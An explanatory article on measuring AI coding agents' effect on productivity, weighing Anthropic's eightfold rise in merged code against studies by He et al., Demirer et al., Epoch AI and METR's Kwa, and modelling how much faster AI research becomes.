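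The factor of eight isn't precisely defined either. Anthropic compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024 in one passage and with 2021 to 2025 in another. Output per engineer was flat through 2024 but rose in 2025, so the choice of baseline matters only if it includes 2025. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation organization METR, adds that Anthropic divides total output by the number of people who contributed code in the previous twelve months. An influx of occasional programmers would therefore tend to lower the figure. Most of the increase came in 2026. Output per contributor was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

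Hatton and colleagues found that programs grew 21% a year before coding agents existed. The eightfold rise isn't comparable with that figure, because merged lines also include replacements for old ones.

The surge extends well beyond AI companies. Anthropic cites about one billion commits on GitHub in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace of roughly 14 billion a year.

### From merged code to finished software

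*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests written per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

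Some of this increase might have happened without AI. To estimate how much, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer's output rose by 50% while the coworkers' output rose by 20%, the estimated effect would be 1.50/1.20 = 1.25, or 25%. They estimated that AI had raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Developers gained about 12% when they first adopted the tools, and the rest came as they used them more.

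The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it. Two other statistical methods gave average effects of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue, plausibly, that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

The developers apparently didn't game their public target by splitting the same work into more pull requests, which would have been the easiest way to do it, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. They also worked only slightly more days. But bug fixes increased even faster than new features, and there are no records of which faults they repaired, so nobody can tell how many of those faults came from the new code. He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplishes.

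The company's reviewers struggled to keep up. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed flat, which suggests that quality didn't fall sharply. But this measure would miss code that works now but is hard to maintain later.

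The company's whole codebase grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026, or roughly 25% a year. That is close to the median rate before coding agents, even though developers were merging changes at an unprecedented pace by the end of that period. Total size responds slowly because a few months of heavy additions are small compared with the existing code.

The company was a favorable place to test AI tools, since it set no limit on spending and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12% and not statistically significant.

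Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and examined later stages between writing code and getting it to users. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Comparing adopters with other developers at the same date could have been misleading, because some of the others were probably using AI privately. With the year-earlier comparison, other changes during that year could be mistaken for effects of AI, although tests with ordinary coding tools found no such effect.

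The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

| What Demirer and colleagues measured | Factor after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain in output is more than 1,600% when measured in lines of code but 30% when measured in releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that agents working alone add nothing to the figure for releases because they can't publish software themselves.

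Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes, testing the product and deciding when it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another, and a value this low means that it mostly can't. Even unlimited AI-written code would then produce only a limited increase in finished software.

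However, a release counts as one whether it contains one new feature or ten. If developers now put more into each release, the factor of 1.3 understates what they achieved. Evidence on users partly addresses this problem. Demirer and colleagues collected data from the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge and found more new apps since mid-2025 but no rise in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which is most of what an AI laboratory's researchers work on.

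Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, measured the size of 25 Java and 25 Python projects in 2021, 2024 and 2026. All were established projects that had begun to use coding agents. Median yearly growth in lines of code fell from 7.3% between 2021 and 2024 to 6.1% between 2024 and 2026 for the Java projects, and from 8.7% to 8.5% for the Python projects. Neither change was statistically significant.

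This is weak evidence that agents have no effect on growth. Marchezan and colleagues did not compare these projects with ones that didn't use agents. Percentage growth often slows as programs age, so agents may have kept it from falling further. Projects that adopted an agent in early 2026 also had no agent during most of their growth in the second interval. Still, a seventeenfold increase in retained code would have been easy to detect. The result fits He and colleagues' finding that AI helps much less in old repositories.

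### Do lines still measure effort?

The best argument for counting lines of code is that they used to take a lot of work to write. In *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*, Willison (2026) writes that a programmer once produced perhaps 50 or 60 lines of finished code on most days and 200 on an extremely good one. If agents let the same person produce 1,000 a day, that is a real improvement, as long as the code is equally well tested and easy to maintain.

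Willison's condition is hard to verify, and it can't be verified from a line count. He also believes that programmers are now limited by how much code they can understand. Someone who can produce code a hundred times faster can't keep track of a hundred times as much. In his view, the time it took to write code also imposed discipline. A programmer who thought of an odd feature would drop the idea if it would take a week to build, but might well go ahead if it takes an hour.

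The main argument against counting lines is that they now take so little effort to produce. The software engineer Charity Majors, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that code became "effectively free and instant" in 2025 and that lines are now disposable. A programmer writing 50 lines a day needed about 200 days to write a 10,000-line program, so the program's length was some evidence of the effort involved, and its owner must have thought it worth that effort. An agent can now write 10,000 lines in an afternoon for someone who just wants to see whether an idea works.

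Line counts have also become a worse guide to spending. Part of the cost of code has moved from programmers' time to computing, and line counts measure neither. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose about twentyfold per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, to $856. Pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold in that time.

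Epoch AI tried to measure effort more directly in a July 2026 study of the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models read each of 7,524 merged pull requests and estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need to make the same change without AI. Epoch instructed them not to rely on length, since a 500-line renaming can be quick and a subtle 60-line change can take a day. Epoch took the middle estimate and spread the hours over the days the contributor worked on the change. The table shows the results for 41 core contributors.

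| Quarter | Days worked, all contributors | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

No one can do 24 hours' worth of unaided work in a day, so the last column suggests that AI is helping some engineers a great deal on some days. Epoch's summary compares the first quarter (2%) with the last (8%). The 2% is only two days out of 101, so the steeper rise from about 1% in late 2025 to 8% is better evidence.

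The three models' estimates mostly ranked the changes in the same order, but on a typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the estimates were all too high by the same factor throughout, the upward trend would still be real. A more serious problem is that the models estimated the time needed to reproduce the exact change. If AI writes 300 complicated lines where an engineer would have written 100 simple ones, the estimate rises, so this measure shares some of the weakness of line counts.

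Epoch also warns that the estimates give only an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were valuable, but Anthropic didn't save four years, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

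### What eight times the code could mean for research

Kwa used Anthropic's factor of eight to estimate how much more research each researcher gets done. In his simplest model, a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking and planning experiments. If M is the increase in code, β the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and AI doesn't help with anything else, then

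gain per researcher = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the apparent eightfold gain already shrinks to about 2.8 (√8), because researchers do more than write code.

The simplest model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Kwa also tried other values, adjusting the speedup in coding each time so that the amount of code still rose eightfold:

| Elasticity | Speedup in coding, per hour | Time spent coding with AI | Gain per researcher |
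|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The gain in research pace hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work, because two effects offset each other. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers spend less time coding and more on everything else, so AI must have made coding extremely fast to explain the eightfold increase in code. If code can easily replace other work, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speedup explains the same increase.

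The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa chose after asking people what seemed reasonable. The gain is 1.9 if researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, and 4.3 if they spent 70%.

The answer also depends on whether each line of code accomplishes as much as before. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for Kwa's middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise in output to 4.4-fold, and the gain per researcher to about 2.1-fold. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of the recent increase, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level.

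Researchers may also be writing a lot of code that barely helps them, as Willison's argument about lost discipline would suggest. Kwa has seen this at METR, where people have built things like a web page showing how a project's tasks depend on one another. His model allows for some code of this kind, but it assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research, when they may be writing more code because it has become fun.

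The elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues found gives some reason to take this seriously. In Kwa's model, an elasticity that low would require AI to make coding about 270 times as fast, with researchers spending less than 2% of their time on it. Kwa rejects such values as implausible. But if human work does constrain software production in general that much, another explanation is that people keep producing code well past the point where it helps. AI research may be different, since researchers can use a script without releasing it.

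Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone make each researcher about 2.5 times as productive, though he says others at METR disagree. In a March 2026 survey of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's early trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

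A gain per researcher still isn't a gain in the pace of research, which also depends on computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

pace of research = (gain per researcher)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With compute held constant, a 2.8-fold gain per researcher makes research 1.8 times as fast, and Kwa's best guess of a 2.5-fold gain makes it 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take about a 3.5-fold gain.

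Anthropic reached a broadly similar conclusion by a method it hasn't published. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, describes the effect as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the pace of its AI progress, and says AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgment. In the quarter before the card came out, Anthropic's engineers merged 5.8 times as much code as in 2024. By Kwa's simplest model and Greenblatt's formula, that would make research about 1.6 times as fast, or 1.4 times after correcting for wordier code. Both estimates are below a doubling, so the rise in code is consistent with the card's conclusion.

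This doesn't show that AI progress as a whole is slow. Kwa estimates that compute grows threefold a year, which by the same formula speeds up research by a factor of 1.6 a year without any help from AI. The pace of research could therefore double with AI responsible for less than half of the increase.

In June, Anthropic still reported large gaps in Claude's ability to choose what to work on. Its researchers had collected 129 moments when a colleague made a poor choice during an investigation, and asked Claude models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude, given the outcome of the work, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the colleague's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

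Anthropic also tests results rather than lines of code, by asking each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

This comes much closer to measuring algorithmic progress than any count of merged code. But Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was, and that the result doesn't apply to real training runs. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already removed most of the inefficiency, Claude Opus 4.8 gained only about 1.5%.
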